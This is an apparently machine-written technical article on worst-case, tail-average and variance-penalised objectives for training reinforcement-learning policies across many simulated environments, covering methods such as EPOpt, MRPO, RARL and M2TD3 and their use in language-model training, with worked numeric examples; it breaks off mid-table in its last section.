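# Worst-case and variance-penalised objectives across environments in reinforcement learning

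## What does it mean to train one policy for many environments?

Reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Engineers usually run the trials in a simulator, which never quite matches the machine or market where the program will later work. A common remedy is to train the program in many versions of the simulator at once. The designer then has to decide what to maximise, because a program can do well on average and still fail badly in a few versions. Some objectives maximise the result in the worst version. Others, which can lead to a different program, maximise the average minus a penalty for how much the results vary between versions.

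### Environments, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for every current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. One run of the policy from a starting state is an episode, and the return of the episode is its total reward:

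G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The transitions are random, and often the policy is too, so the return G varies between episodes. The goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

An environment e is a fully specified decision process, including its dynamics, rewards and starting states. J(π,e) is the expected return of policy π in e. Training one policy for many environments means choosing a single π based on its expected return in every environment.

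*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) builds such a collection from a simulated hopping robot that earns reward for forward speed. Its members share the same states and actions but differ in torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia. Torso mass, for instance, follows a bell curve centred on 6 and cut off at 3 and 9. Ordinary policies trained at a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 made the robot fall over at masses only slightly different from the one used in training. A policy trained across the whole range of masses, with the training concentrated on the bad cases, kept the robot hopping at nearly all of them. These results date from 2016 and come from networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so they are more useful as an illustration of the problem than as a measure of how large it is today.

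The policy does not observe the mass or the friction. Rajeswaran and colleagues impose this restriction because, in the cases they have in mind, nobody knows the friction of the real floor. A policy that observed e could switch to the best behaviour for that e, so there would be no trade-off between environments. A policy that looks only at the current state has to use the same action probabilities in that state in every environment. A policy with memory can do somewhat better if the early part of the episode reveals which environment it is in.

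The environment also stays the same throughout each episode. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, describe two situations where this is reasonable. Mass-produced robot arms may differ slightly because of manufacturing error, or a single arm may age, but hardly at all within one short episode.

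This assumption changes the numbers. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, use a toy process that pays 1 at each step and then either continues, with probability X, or stops for good. X is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Draw X once per episode, and the expected return for a given X is 1/(1 − γX), which for γ = 0.9 averages about 2.56. Draw X afresh at every step, and the average falls to 1/(1 − γ/2), about 1.82. That is also the return in a single environment with X set to its mean of one half. So a designer who merges all the environments into one averaged environment, or reshuffles the physics at every step, is solving a different problem. (The worst case, X = 0, pays 1 under either scheme.)

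Environments can differ in ways other than their physics. Saengkyongam, Thams and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Policy Learning*, give the example of hospitals whose patient data come from different distributions. They want a policy that also performs well in environments not used in training. They treat the environments as a fixed set, without probabilities, and judge a policy by its performance in the worst one. Rajeswaran and colleagues put a probability distribution over their environments, which an average requires but a worst case does not.

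### The objectives

The table compares three policies across four equally likely environments, A to D. Columns A to D show the expected returns J(π,e), and the last column shows the variance of the four expected returns in each row.

| Policy | A | B | C | D | Mean | Minimum | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 1200 |
| Q | 80 | 80 | 75 | 65 | 75 | 65 | 37.5 |
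| R | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The average-case objective is the mean over the environment distribution:

maximise Eₑ[J(π,e)]

Domain randomisation, which trains on environments drawn at random from a fixed distribution, uses this objective. Policy P ranks first, with a mean return of 80. Its return is 80 points lower in D than elsewhere, but this lowers the mean by only 20 points.

The worst-case objective, also called max-min, is

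maximise minₑ J(π,e)

where the minimum runs over an uncertainty set, the environments that the designer wants covered. Q now comes first with 65. Probabilities play no part in this. If D turned up once in a million episodes instead of once in four, Q would still win, and many researchers regard that as a defect. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis overly pessimistic, on the ground that it treats the environment as an adversary of the agent. Valdettaro and Faisal (2024), in *Offline Bayesian Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification and Posterior Value Optimisation*, prefer the plain average for a similar reason, and add that Bayesian decision theory recommends it: given a belief about which environment is the real one, the rational choice maximises expected value under that belief.

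The size of the uncertainty set also matters a great deal. Researchers often express uncertainty about transition probabilities with a Dirichlet distribution, which never entirely rules out any transition rule. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2016) point out that this makes the max-min criterion useless, because the worst case is then taken over every conceivable dynamics. They suggest taking the minimum over a finite selection of plausible environments instead.

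Between the average and the worst case lies the tail average, which finance and much of the technical literature call conditional value at risk (CVaR):

maximise the mean of J(π,e) over the worst fraction ε of environments

Setting ε = 1 gives the average, and ε near 0 gives the worst case. Rajeswaran and colleagues use this objective as a softer version of max-min. At ε = 1/2, P scores 60, the mean of 100 and 20, while Q scores 70. Q leads when ε is below 3/4, the two tie at 73.3 when ε = 3/4, and P leads above that.

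A percentile is related to the tail average but cruder. It gives the level that a policy reaches in all but a fraction ε of the environments. At ε = 0.3, the percentile for P is 100, because P reaches that level in three out of four environments, and it would still be 100 however low the return in D was. The tail average for P at the same ε is about 33.

The variance-penalised objective is

maximise Eₑ[J(π,e)] − β Varₑ[J(π,e)]

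with β setting the price of variation. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) derives a penalty of this kind for tasks that differ only in their reward functions. In the example P scores 80 − 1200β, Q scores 75 − 37.5β and R scores 50. P leads only while β is below about 0.0043. Q leads from there up to β = 2/3. Beyond that R leads, although Q earns more than R in all four environments, because past that price the penalty on Q's small spread outweighs its 25-point advantage in the mean. The value of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Variance is in squared units of return, so a designer who multiplies every reward by ten has to divide β by ten to keep the same ranking.

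Regret compares a policy with the best that anyone could have done in the same environment. Writing J*(e) for the highest return that any policy achieves in e, the usual objective is

minimise maxₑ [J*(e) − J(π,e)]

If P, Q and R are the only policies available, the best return is 100 in each of A, B and C, and 65 in D. The largest regret is then 45 for P, 25 for Q and 50 for R, so Q is again the best choice. Regret penalises a low return only where another policy does better, so an environment where every policy does equally badly does not affect the choice.

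Benyamine and colleagues express several of these objectives in one framework. They treat the transition rule as random, which makes J(π,e) a random number, and then apply a risk measure, a function that turns a random number into a single score. The expectation gives the average case. The essential infimum, the lowest value ignoring events of probability zero, gives the worst case. Value at risk gives the percentile, and CVaR gives the tail average. All four are monotone, which means a policy that does at least as well as another in every environment never gets a lower score. The mean minus β times the variance is not monotone, as Q and R show. Regret does not fit the framework directly because it needs J*(e) as well as J(π,e).

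### Variation within an environment and between environments

Average return does not reflect any kind of spread in the returns. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) gives the textbook example, in which an agent that maximises expected return is indifferent between a certain 100 and a coin flip that pays 0 or 200. For a fleet of robots, it matters a great deal when the coin is flipped. If it is flipped in every episode, each robot gets a mix of 0s and 200s, but if it is flipped only once, at the factory, half the robots get 0 in every episode.

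Ghavamzadeh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of variation in a policy's returns. When a fixed policy is run several times in one environment, its returns differ because the transitions and rewards are partly random. They call this internal uncertainty. When the same policy is run many times in each of several sampled environments, the spread in average returns between environments is parametric uncertainty. Other writers call variation within an environment aleatoric and variation between environments epistemic.

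The law of total variance makes the split exact. Valdettaro and Faisal apply it to the return:

Var(G) = Varₑ(E[G | e]) + Eₑ(Var[G | e])

Since E[G | e] is J(π,e), the first term of the sum is the between-environment variance in the table above. The second term is the within-environment variance, averaged over environments.

Suppose policy P earns exactly 100 in every episode in A, B and C. In D it falls over and earns 0 in four episodes out of five, and earns 100 in the fifth, so its expected return there is 20. The variance within D is 1600, which comes to 400 when averaged over the four environments. Adding the 1200 between environments gives a total of 1600. A second policy that earns 100 in four episodes out of five and 0 in the fifth, in every environment, also has a total variance of 1600, but all of it comes from chance within each environment. P is close to useless to anyone in D,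 but the two policies can't be told apart when episodes from the four environments are pooled, because both earn 100 in 80 per cent of episodes and 0 in the rest.

J(π,e) is an average over episodes, so every objective in the previous section ignores random variation between episodes in the same environment. The worst case, the tail average over environments, the between-environment variance penalty and the largest regret are all meant to control differences between environments, which the average-case objective does not control.

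Much of the work on variance penalties uses almost the same formulas for the opposite aim, which is to reduce the variability of returns within a single environment. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) maximises E[G] − β Var(G), where G is the return in one environment. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* (2021) also penalises variability within one environment, and reports much steadier returns with a mean that compares well with its baselines. Such a penalty does not address the problem in D, because the variance of P's return in environment A alone would be zero.

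*Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization* (2023) addresses the between-environment term by estimating how much a policy's value varies across plausible transition rules. *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) guards against both kinds of variation at once by applying CVaR to the total return, whereas earlier work had generally treated one kind or the other. The drawback is that a criterion on the total return alone would give P and the imagined policy the same score.

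The word "epistemic" can mislead here because the same formulas cover two situations, and the word suits only the first. In the first, a designer faces one real environment but does not yet know which it is. Valdettaro and Faisal note that the between-environment term then tends to zero as data accumulate, while the variation due to luck may remain. In the second, a single controller has to run many different systems, such as the robot arms of Tanabe and colleagues. More data can reveal exactly how the arms vary, but the differences in return remain.

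### Where the objectives come from

The worst-case objective comes from robust control, the branch of control engineering that designs controllers for machines whose properties are only roughly known. Rajeswaran and colleagues write that robust control typically analyses the worst case without assuming a probability distribution over the possible machines, and that most results are confined to linear systems or to decision processes with finitely many states. By 1973, Satia and Lave had taken a worst-case approach to uncertain transition probabilities. The standard references are Iyengar (2005) and a closely related treatment that Nilim and El Ghaoui published the same year. Iyengar attached a set of possible transition probabilities to each state-action pair and showed that, under a condition on these sets, a form of dynamic programming still works. The resulting model is called a robust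 Markov decision process, and its uncertainty set corresponds to the list A to D in the example.

The variance penalty comes from finance, where an investor using mean-variance choice accepts a lower expected return in exchange for a steadier one. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues name finance as the main motive for risk-sensitive criteria in general, and mention process control and clinical decisions among the other uses. *Variance Penalized On-Policy and Off-Policy Actor-Critic* traces the penalty in Markov decision processes to work by Filar, Kallenberg and Lee in 1989. That line of work penalises the variance of the return itself, while a penalty between environments uses the variance of J(π,e) across environments.

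## How do methods train on the worst environments they have sampled?

The worst-case and tail objectives use expected returns J(π,e), which a training program has to estimate from rollouts. A rollout is one episode run with the current policy in one environment, and its return is a noisy estimate of J(π,e). The simplest methods run the policy in a random batch of environments and give more weight in the next update to the rollouts with low returns. They differ mainly in whether they discard the better rollouts or only reduce their weight.

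### Updating on the worst fraction of rollouts

EPOpt, the method behind the hopping robot that coped with nearly all torso masses, aims to maximise the tail average. It repeats five steps:

1. Draw N environments from the environment distribution.
2. Run one rollout in each with the current policy, and record its return.
3. Find the ε-percentile of the N returns.
4. Keep only the rollouts whose return is at or below that percentile.
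5. Take one policy-gradient step on the rollouts that remain.

A policy-gradient step changes the policy's parameters to make high-return rollouts more likely and low-return rollouts less likely. Rajeswaran and colleagues used N = 240 and, in their main experiments, ε = 0.1, so each update used 24 rollouts of up to 1,000 time steps. For step 5 they used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far one update can move the policy, but any policy-gradient method would work.

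The gradient needs more care than the five steps suggest. Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from each return before deciding how strongly to reinforce the rollout. For the average-case objective any constant baseline gives the right direction on average, and a good one only reduces noise. The tail average behaves differently, because the set of rollouts in the tail changes as the policy changes. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the correct formula:

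∇CVaR = E[ ∇log p(rollout) · (G − ν) | G ≤ ν ]

Here p is the probability of the rollout under the policy, G is its return and ν is the ε-percentile of the return. Differentiating the tail average produces two terms, one from the changing probabilities of the rollouts and one from the movement of the threshold ν. Because the tail always has probability ε, the second term equals −ν times the change in probability below the threshold. The baseline is therefore ν, and replacing it with another constant would generally give the wrong gradient.

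Tamar and colleagues show that without the baseline, the estimate stays wrong however many rollouts the program collects, and the error can be arbitrarily large. For example, the hopping robot's returns are positive, so without a baseline the update gives each of the 24 worst rollouts a positive weight and makes all of them more likely. Rajeswaran and colleagues tried this update without a baseline after 100 ordinary iterations, and performance dropped very quickly.

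EPOpt uses a somewhat different baseline from the one in the formula. It fits a linear function of time-dependent features to the kept rollouts alone, so the baseline tracks the typical return inside the tail rather than the return at the tail's upper edge. The consistency proof does not cover this choice, which is justified by its good results in the experiments. Even the exact formula needs many rollouts when ε is small. Only εN rollouts count, so keeping 24 of them at ε = 0.01 would take 2,400 per update.

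### Why training starts with the average

Filtering from the first iteration made learning unstable when ε was small. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore ran the first 100 iterations with ε = 1, which keeps every rollout, and switched to the target value for the next 100. They suggest that the filter mostly penalises poor rollouts, which may restrict the early exploration that finds good ones.

The gradient can vanish when many rollouts fail with the same return. Suppose an early policy falls over at once in 200 of 240 rollouts, earning 0, and succeeds in the other 40. At ε = 0.1 the percentile ν is 0, so G − ν is 0 for every rollout in the tail and the gradient is zero. The 40 successes contain all the useful information, but the gradient excludes them because they lie above the cut-off. Greenberg and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, call this "blindness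 to success". They lower the risk level gradually from 1 to its target, and meanwhile sample risky conditions more often so that bad outcomes still appear in the batch.

### Bad luck and bad environments

Step 3 of EPOpt ranks rollouts by the return G of a single episode, whereas the objective uses the expected return J(π,e). A rollout can land in the worst tenth because its environment is hard for the policy or because the episode went badly by chance.

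In 240 rollouts, policy P and the imagined second policy each fail about 48 times. P fails only in D, while the second policy fails about 12 times in each environment. With ε = 0.2, EPOpt keeps the worst 48 rollouts from each policy, all with return 0. The kept returns are therefore identical, even though the tail average over environments is 20 for P and 80 for the second policy.

Averaging several rollouts per environment would separate the two. Ten rollouts in D reduce the standard deviation of the estimate from 40 to about 13. But with the same 240 rollouts per update, the program could visit only 24 environments, and the worst tenth would be two or three of them. One rollout per environment was probably enough in the hopper experiments. After training with ε = 0.1, the 10th percentile of returns within each environment was close to the expected return, so luck had little influence on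 the final policy.

Some designers want to guard against both kinds of failure. *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization* (Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues, 2019) defines the tail over the joint randomness of environment and episode. Its method minimises the average loss, subject to the mean loss in the worst fraction ε staying below a limit. A multiplier on this constraint rises while the policy violates it and falls once the policy satisfies it. Every rollout contributes through the average, which avoids the vanishing gradient in the example above. On simulated walking and hopping robots, this gave better worst-case results than training on the average alone, and better average results than training on the worst case alone.

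### MRPO: keeping some good environments

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Monotonic Robust Policy Optimization with Model Discrepancy*, object that EPOpt improves the worst case at the expense of the average because it discards all the better rollouts. Their method, MRPO, keeps the worst environments together with some in which the policy does well. It starts from a lower bound. Let w be the environment in which the current policy π does worst, and let π′ be the policy after the update. Then

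J(π′,w) ≥ Eₑ[J(π′,e)] − C · Eₑ[D(w,e)] − (a penalty for the change from π to π′)

D(w,e) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the transition probabilities of w and e differ along the path the policy takes in w. The constant C is 2γ·r_max/(1 − γ)², where r_max is the largest reward in absolute value. If the sampled environments resemble w and the policy changes little, a policy that does well on average cannot do very badly in w. Training on the average over suitably chosen environments should therefore raise the worst case too.

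The bound is very weak as a numerical guarantee. With γ = 0.99, C is 19,800 times r_max, while no discounted return can exceed 100 times r_max. If rewards are never negative, the bound falls below zero and becomes uninformative once the average of D exceeds about 0.005. In a deterministic simulator, D is 1 wherever two values of the robot's mass lead to different next states.

Jiang and colleagues ran into the size of C themselves: used as the theory prescribes, it would leave very few rollouts to train on. They also could not compute D without great expense. So they assume that transition probabilities change at most in proportion to the physical parameters, measure the distance between parameter values, and absorb all the constants into one adjustable number κ:

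score(e) = J(π,e) − κ · distance(e,w)

MRPO trains on every environment whose score is at least that of w. The score of w is J(π,w) because its distance from itself is zero. So MRPO trains on an environment if its return exceeds the return in w by at least κ times its distance from w.

For policy P, the worst environment is D, with a return of 20. If C, B and A are at distances 1, 2 and 3 from D, then κ = 30 gives them scores of 70, 40 and 10, so MRPO trains on D, C and B and drops A. With κ = 50 it keeps only D and C, and with κ = 90 only D. With κ = 0 it keeps every environment, which is ordinary domain randomisation. Of the fixed values that Jiang and colleagues tried on the hopping robot, κ = 5 gave the best average return and κ = 60 gave the best return over the worst tenth. In their main experiments they raised κ gradually, much as EPOpt lowers ε from 1.

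The "monotonic" in the name refers to a theorem that the return in the worst environment never falls from one iteration to the next. This could fail if an update improved the return in w but reduced it in another environment, which then became the new minimum. To deal with this, the theorem assumes that the worst-case returns at successive iterations are similar, on the grounds that the trust region keeps each policy close to the previous one. This assumes much of what the theorem is meant to prove.

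The theorem also assumes an idealised algorithm with access to the expected return in every environment and the true differences between their dynamics. The experiments instead sampled 100 environments per iteration and ran one rollout in each, so a single unlucky episode could make an environment count as the worst. Jiang and colleagues also found that a single worst environment does not represent all the bad ones when several parameters vary, so they used the worst tenth of the sample. The evidence for the practical version of MRPO is therefore experimental. In 2021 tests with small networks, it had a higher return over the worst tenth of environments than domain randomisation and a version of EPOpt in five of six simulated control tasks.

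### Changing the weights instead of discarding rollouts

A percentile cut-off gives full weight to a rollout just below the percentile and none to one just above it. Exponential reweighting avoids this jump by multiplying each environment's weight by exp(−ηJ(π,e)) and then rescaling the weights to sum to one. A larger η shifts more weight to environments with low returns.

For policy P and η = 0.02, the factor is exp(−2) ≈ 0.135 for A, B and C and exp(−0.4) ≈ 0.670 for D. If the weights start equal, one step raises D's share from 25 per cent to about 62 per cent and lowers the others to about 13 per cent each. For policy Q, whose returns are closer together, D's share would rise only to about 30 per cent.

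If the program recomputes the weights from equal shares at each step, D's weight stays at 62 per cent for as long as the returns stay the same. If it multiplies the previous weights again, D's weight reaches 89 per cent after two steps and 98 per cent after three. The second method approaches the pure worst-case objective, so designers often mix in a fixed uniform share to keep some weight on the other environments.

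Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, state precisely what the first version optimises. "Distributionally robust" means that the worst case is over the probabilities of the groups. A hypothetical adversary chooses those probabilities to make the average return low, but receives a bonus, proportional to 1/η, for spreading them evenly. Its best choice is exactly the exponential weights. The resulting objective differs from the true worst case by at most log(B)/η, where B is the number of environments.

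With four environments and η = 0.02, that gap can be as large as 69 points, on returns that run from 0 to 100. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 5 points would require an η of about 0.28, which gives D nearly all the weight in the example. When returns differ this much, it is hard to keep the weights stable and spread out while also closely approximating the worst case.

### Language models trained on groups of problems

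Recent work applies tail and group objectives to training language models on problems with checkable answers. Each problem, or prompt, sets the starting state, the model's answer is the rollout, and an automatic checker typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the mean for that prompt. If the answers are all right or all wrong, every difference is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. Drawing prompts uniformly gives an average-case objective, the counterpart of domain randomisation.

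*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a tail objective without defining any groups. A single question gives a reward of 0 or 1, which gives very little information about where the tail lies, so the method bundles five questions and uses the number of correct answers as the score. Bundles below the 20th percentile receive extra weight, those between the 20th and 80th receive ordinary weight, and those above the 80th receive none.

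A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 46.65 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.41 for GRPO and 43.87 for DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces prompts whose answers all earned the same reward. During training, the mean reward was almost the same as under GRPO, but the lower-tail average was clearly higher, as expected from a tail objective. On two easier benchmarks, the average was 68.25 with bundles of five, 66.65 with bundles of ten and 65.80 with single questions. The method still can't separate luck from difficulty, because a low score can come from five hard questions or from careless answers to easy ones. A correct answer in a low-scoring bundle also gets the same weight as the wrong answers beside it.

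Panaganti and colleagues group prompts by how difficult each one currently is for the model. For each prompt, they record whether at least one of eight sampled answers is correct (pass@8) and average the results over recent attempts. They then sort the prompts by this average into bins, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent, and test two separate changes to GRPO.

The first change reweights the prompts. The program keeps a running average of the training loss in each bin and multiplies the updates from that bin by an exponential weight. It uses the mean loss per prompt, so a rare bin can gain as much weight as a common one.

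The second change keeps the average at four answers per prompt but gives more to the bins where extra samples are most useful. Panaganti and colleagues show that the update is least noisy when each bin's number of answers per prompt is proportional to the square root of its variance. If two equally common bins have variances of 1 and 9, they should get 2 and 6 answers per prompt instead of 4 and 4, which lowers the noise by a fifth. The program only approximates this rule, because it has to learn from results which numbers work well.

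The table gives pass@8 in per cent on the test benchmarks for three sizes of the open model Qwen3, using the best checkpoint of each run.

| Model size (parameters) | Uniform GRPO | Reweighted prompts | Reallocated answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.74 | 55.68 | 56.14 |
| 4 billion | 56.31 | 63.70 | 62.27 |
| 8 billion | 62.04 | 67.60 | 67.75 |

The gains in overall performance are between 5 and 7.4 percentage points, or 9 to 13 per cent in relative terms. The only evidence that the worst group improved comes from a small additional study on the MATH benchmark, in which that group's accuracy was 39.6 per cent with reweighted prompts, compared with 33.9 per cent under GRPO.

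Difficulty bins are also an awkward stand-in for environments. A prompt leaves its bin when the model gets better at it, so the success rate in the lowest bin stays below 10 per cent whatever the model learns. Most of the weight moved towards bins 6 to 8 rather than the lowest bin, although the model already solved prompts in bins 6 to 8 more often than not within eight attempts. This is probably because the GRPO loss is about zero both when every answer is right and when every answer is wrong, as Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multi-Task GRPO*. A group in which the model fails completely can therefore look the same as one it has mastered. Favouring bins 6 to 8 may well help learning, since prompts of middling difficulty give the most informative comparisons, but it differs from maximising the worst case.

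Ramesh and colleagues base the weights on rewards instead, and their groups are fixed tasks, so their experiments are much closer to the problem of many environments. They first tried strict worst-task weighting on three kinds of puzzle. Almost all the weight stayed on the worst task until another became worse, then jumped to that one. One of the three received almost no weight after the early steps. They therefore score each task by its latest improvement plus λ times its reward, and shift weight towards tasks with low scores. A weak task that is already improving quickly then gains less weight, and a large λ brings back strict worst-task weighting.

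Weights alone were not enough, because prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong produce no update, and some tasks have more of these prompts than others. If they make up 80 per cent of one task and 50 per cent of another, equal sampling gives the second task two and a half times as many useful prompts. Ramesh and colleagues oversample tasks with more of these prompts until the useful prompts match the intended weights.

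On nine puzzle tasks, with λ = 1.2, accuracy on the worst task was 16 percentage points higher than with GRPO and 6 points higher than with DAPO, but average accuracy was lower. Accuracy on the worst task reached 46.3 per cent, compared with 41.1 per cent for the best of several runs that trained on one family of puzzles after another. With a larger model, on a mixture of mathematics, science questions and puzzles, accuracy on the worst task was 12.6 points higher than DAPO's 25 per cent.

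## How do methods search for the worst environment with an adversary?

EPOpt and MRPO find bad environments by drawing many at random and checking which give low returns. This is wasteful when bad environments are rare. If one environment in 10,000 makes the robot fall over, a batch of 240 will include one only about once in 42 updates. An adversary is a second part of the training program that searches for these environments directly. It adjusts the environment to lower the policy's return while the policy learns to perform well despite the changes.

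### A game between two policies

The best-known method of this kind is RARL, which Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that nobody can list every way a simulator differs from reality, but that many differences act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion at the points of contact. RARL therefore trains a second policy that pushes the robot. The designer chooses where the pushes land, such as on the foot of a hopping robot or both feet of a two-legged walker.

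At every time step both policies observe the state and act. The robot's policy, called the protagonist, receives the reward r, and the adversary receives −r. Whatever one gains the other loses, which makes this a zero-sum game. Writing ν for the adversary's policy, the objective is

max over π of min over ν of J(π,ν)

Training alternates between two phases:

1. Hold the adversary fixed and improve the protagonist for a set number of policy-gradient iterations.
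2. Hold the protagonist fixed and improve the adversary for a set number of iterations.

The adversary has to keep learning, because a protagonist that always faced the same pushes could simply memorise how to counter them.

Like ε in the tail average, the limit on the adversary's force in RARL controls how much training concentrates on worse outcomes. A limit of zero gives ordinary training. If the limit is too high, the protagonist can never succeed and has nothing to learn from, which is one reason some later adversaries maximise regret instead. The force limit is harder to interpret than ε because it does not correspond to any known share of environments.

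Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random starts, using small networks. On four simulated robots, the RARL policies had a higher mean return than ordinary TRPO policies even when nothing pushed the robot during the test. This is surprising because the ordinary policies had trained for exactly those conditions. The adversary probably helped training find better policies, as well as making them more robust.

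### Why taking turns can fail

Tanabe and colleagues show with a small example that alternating training can move away from the solution. Let x stand for the policy, y for the environment and f for the return:

f(x,y) = y² − x² + αxy

The policy chooses x to maximise f, and the adversary chooses y to minimise it. The worst-case return of a given x is −(1 + α²/4)x², so the policy's best choice is x = 0, and the adversary's best reply is y = 0.

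Suppose each player optimises fully before the other moves. The best x for a given y is αy/2, and the best y for a given x is −αx/2. If α = 3 and y starts at 1, the first three rounds go as follows.

| Round | New x | New y | Worst-case return of x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | −2.25 | −7.3 |
| 2 | −3.38 | 5.06 | −37.0 |
| 3 | 7.59 | −11.39 | −187.4 |

Each reply overshoots, and y grows by a factor of 2.25 per round. The same happens for any α above 2.

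Now let both players take a small gradient step at the same time, with step size η:

x ← x + η(3y − 2x)
y ← y − η(3x + 2y)

Substituting these into x² + y² shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from the solution by (1 − 2η)² + 9η². This factor is below 1 when η is less than 4/13, or about 0.31. At η = 0.1 it is 0.73. Starting from x = 0 and y = 1, the players move to (0.3, 0.8), then (0.48, 0.55), then (0.55, 0.30). After 20 steps they are about 0.04 from the solution.

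Divergence depends more on how many steps each player takes per turn than on the alternation itself. With η = 0.1, alternating training converges when each player takes up to seven steps per turn and diverges at eight or more. RARL runs a limited number of iterations per phase, so it need not diverge. Tanabe and colleagues accept that stopping each phase early would help, but they also point out that RARL's value estimates do not take the environment as an input, so the quantity being estimated changes whenever the adversary does.

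Small simultaneous steps do not always fix this either. For f = 3xy, without the squared terms, each step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by 1 + 9η², so the players spiral outwards however small η is.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates the other's reply. In the example, a policy that expected the reply y = −1.5x would face a return of −3.25x² and choose x = 0 at once. The paper combines this idea with a restrained adversary that makes the environments harder as training goes on, and reports better results than robust and non-robust baselines on two tasks.

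### M2TD3: searching over the simulator's parameters

Tanabe and colleagues' method, M2TD3, searches over simulator parameters, such as mass or friction, and keeps them fixed during each episode. On most of 19 simulated tasks, it had a higher worst-case return than domain randomisation.

The method extends TD3, a standard actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the policy. The critic is a second network, which predicts the return that follows from taking an action a in a state s, and the actor learns by shifting towards actions with higher predictions. M2TD3 gives the critic the environment's parameters, written ω, as an extra input. After a transition to state s′ with reward r, the critic trains towards

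Q(s,a,ω) ≈ r + γQ(s′,π(s′),ω)

The policy still does not observe ω, so it has to compromise between environments. But the program can now store transitions from many environments in one memory and learn from all of them, because each stored transition includes its own ω. It can also calculate how the predicted return would change if ω changed slightly, without running new episodes.

The program keeps an estimate ω̂ of the worst parameters. At every second time step it moves the policy's parameters θ up the gradient of the predicted return, and moves ω̂ down it:

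θ ← θ + λ∇Q̄(θ,ω̂), with the gradient taken in θ
ω̂ ← ω̂ − λ∇Q̄(θ,ω̂), with the gradient taken in ω̂

Here λ is the step size and Q̄ is the critic's prediction averaged over 100 stored states. Simultaneous steps like these converged in the example, but a neural network's predictions are far less regular than a quadratic.

A single ω̂ can therefore get stuck, because the predicted return may have several local minima as ω varies. The policy would then become robust around one of them and stay weak elsewhere. The lowest point also moves. When Tanabe and colleagues varied the friction for a simulated running robot, the worst value switched between 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training.

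M2TD3 keeps five candidates for the worst environment. At each update, it finds the candidate with the lowest predicted return, improves the policy against it, and adjusts only that candidate. To keep the candidates useful, M2TD3 replaces one with a random draw when it lies within a set distance of another or has been the worst in no more than about 5 per cent of recent updates.

The program also needs a sampler to choose the environments for its episodes. For the first 100,000 time steps, the sampler draws them uniformly from the whole range, because the critic cannot locate a bad region without data from it. After that, it draws environments near the candidates, favouring the candidates that most often come out worst. It narrows its spread to a tenth of the initial value by halfway through training, so that the policy learns from the states it would reach in the worst environment, which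 may differ from those it reaches elsewhere.

Tanabe and colleagues tested these parts on a task in which a cart balances a pole whose mass ranges from 1 to 31. They trained each version ten times and measured the return at ten masses. The ± figures are standard errors.

| Version | Worst-case return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 577 ± 129 | 810 |
| 5 candidates | 822 ± 113 | 966 |
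| 10 candidates | 907 ± 89 | 989 |
| 5, without replacing candidates that are close together | 907 ± 88 | 908 |
| 5, without replacing candidates that are rarely the worst | 541 ± 145 | 690 |

The gap between one candidate and ten is only about twice its standard error, which is fair evidence that having several helps, but the gap between five and ten could easily be chance. Replacing candidates that are rarely the worst also seems to matter, because five candidates did no better than one without this rule. Replacing candidates that are close together made no clear difference.

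The candidates form a group of adversaries, each proposing one environment. A designer could apply the same idea to RARL by training several adversary policies and drawing one per episode, so that the protagonist can't specialise against a single opponent. M2TD3 improves the policy only against the worst member of the group, while a variant called SoftM2TD3 improves the policy's average performance against all the members, weighting each by how often it has been the worst. These weights are nearly equal early in training, so SoftM2TD3 resembles domain randomisation at that stage.

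### Adversaries that act at every step

A RARL adversary chooses a new force at every step, whereas an M2TD3 candidate environment stays the same for a whole episode. An adversary that can change the environment mid-episode can combine the worst parts of several environments, even in ways that would never occur in deployment.

Suppose a delivery robot climbs a ramp and then crosses a carpet. Low friction makes the ramp difficult, and high friction makes the carpet difficult. A fast policy gets a reward of 10 on each stretch where the friction is favourable and 2 where it is not. A careful policy gets 4 on each stretch whatever the friction.

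| Policy | Low friction throughout | High friction throughout | Adversary changes friction between stretches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2 + 10 = 12 | 10 + 2 = 12 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
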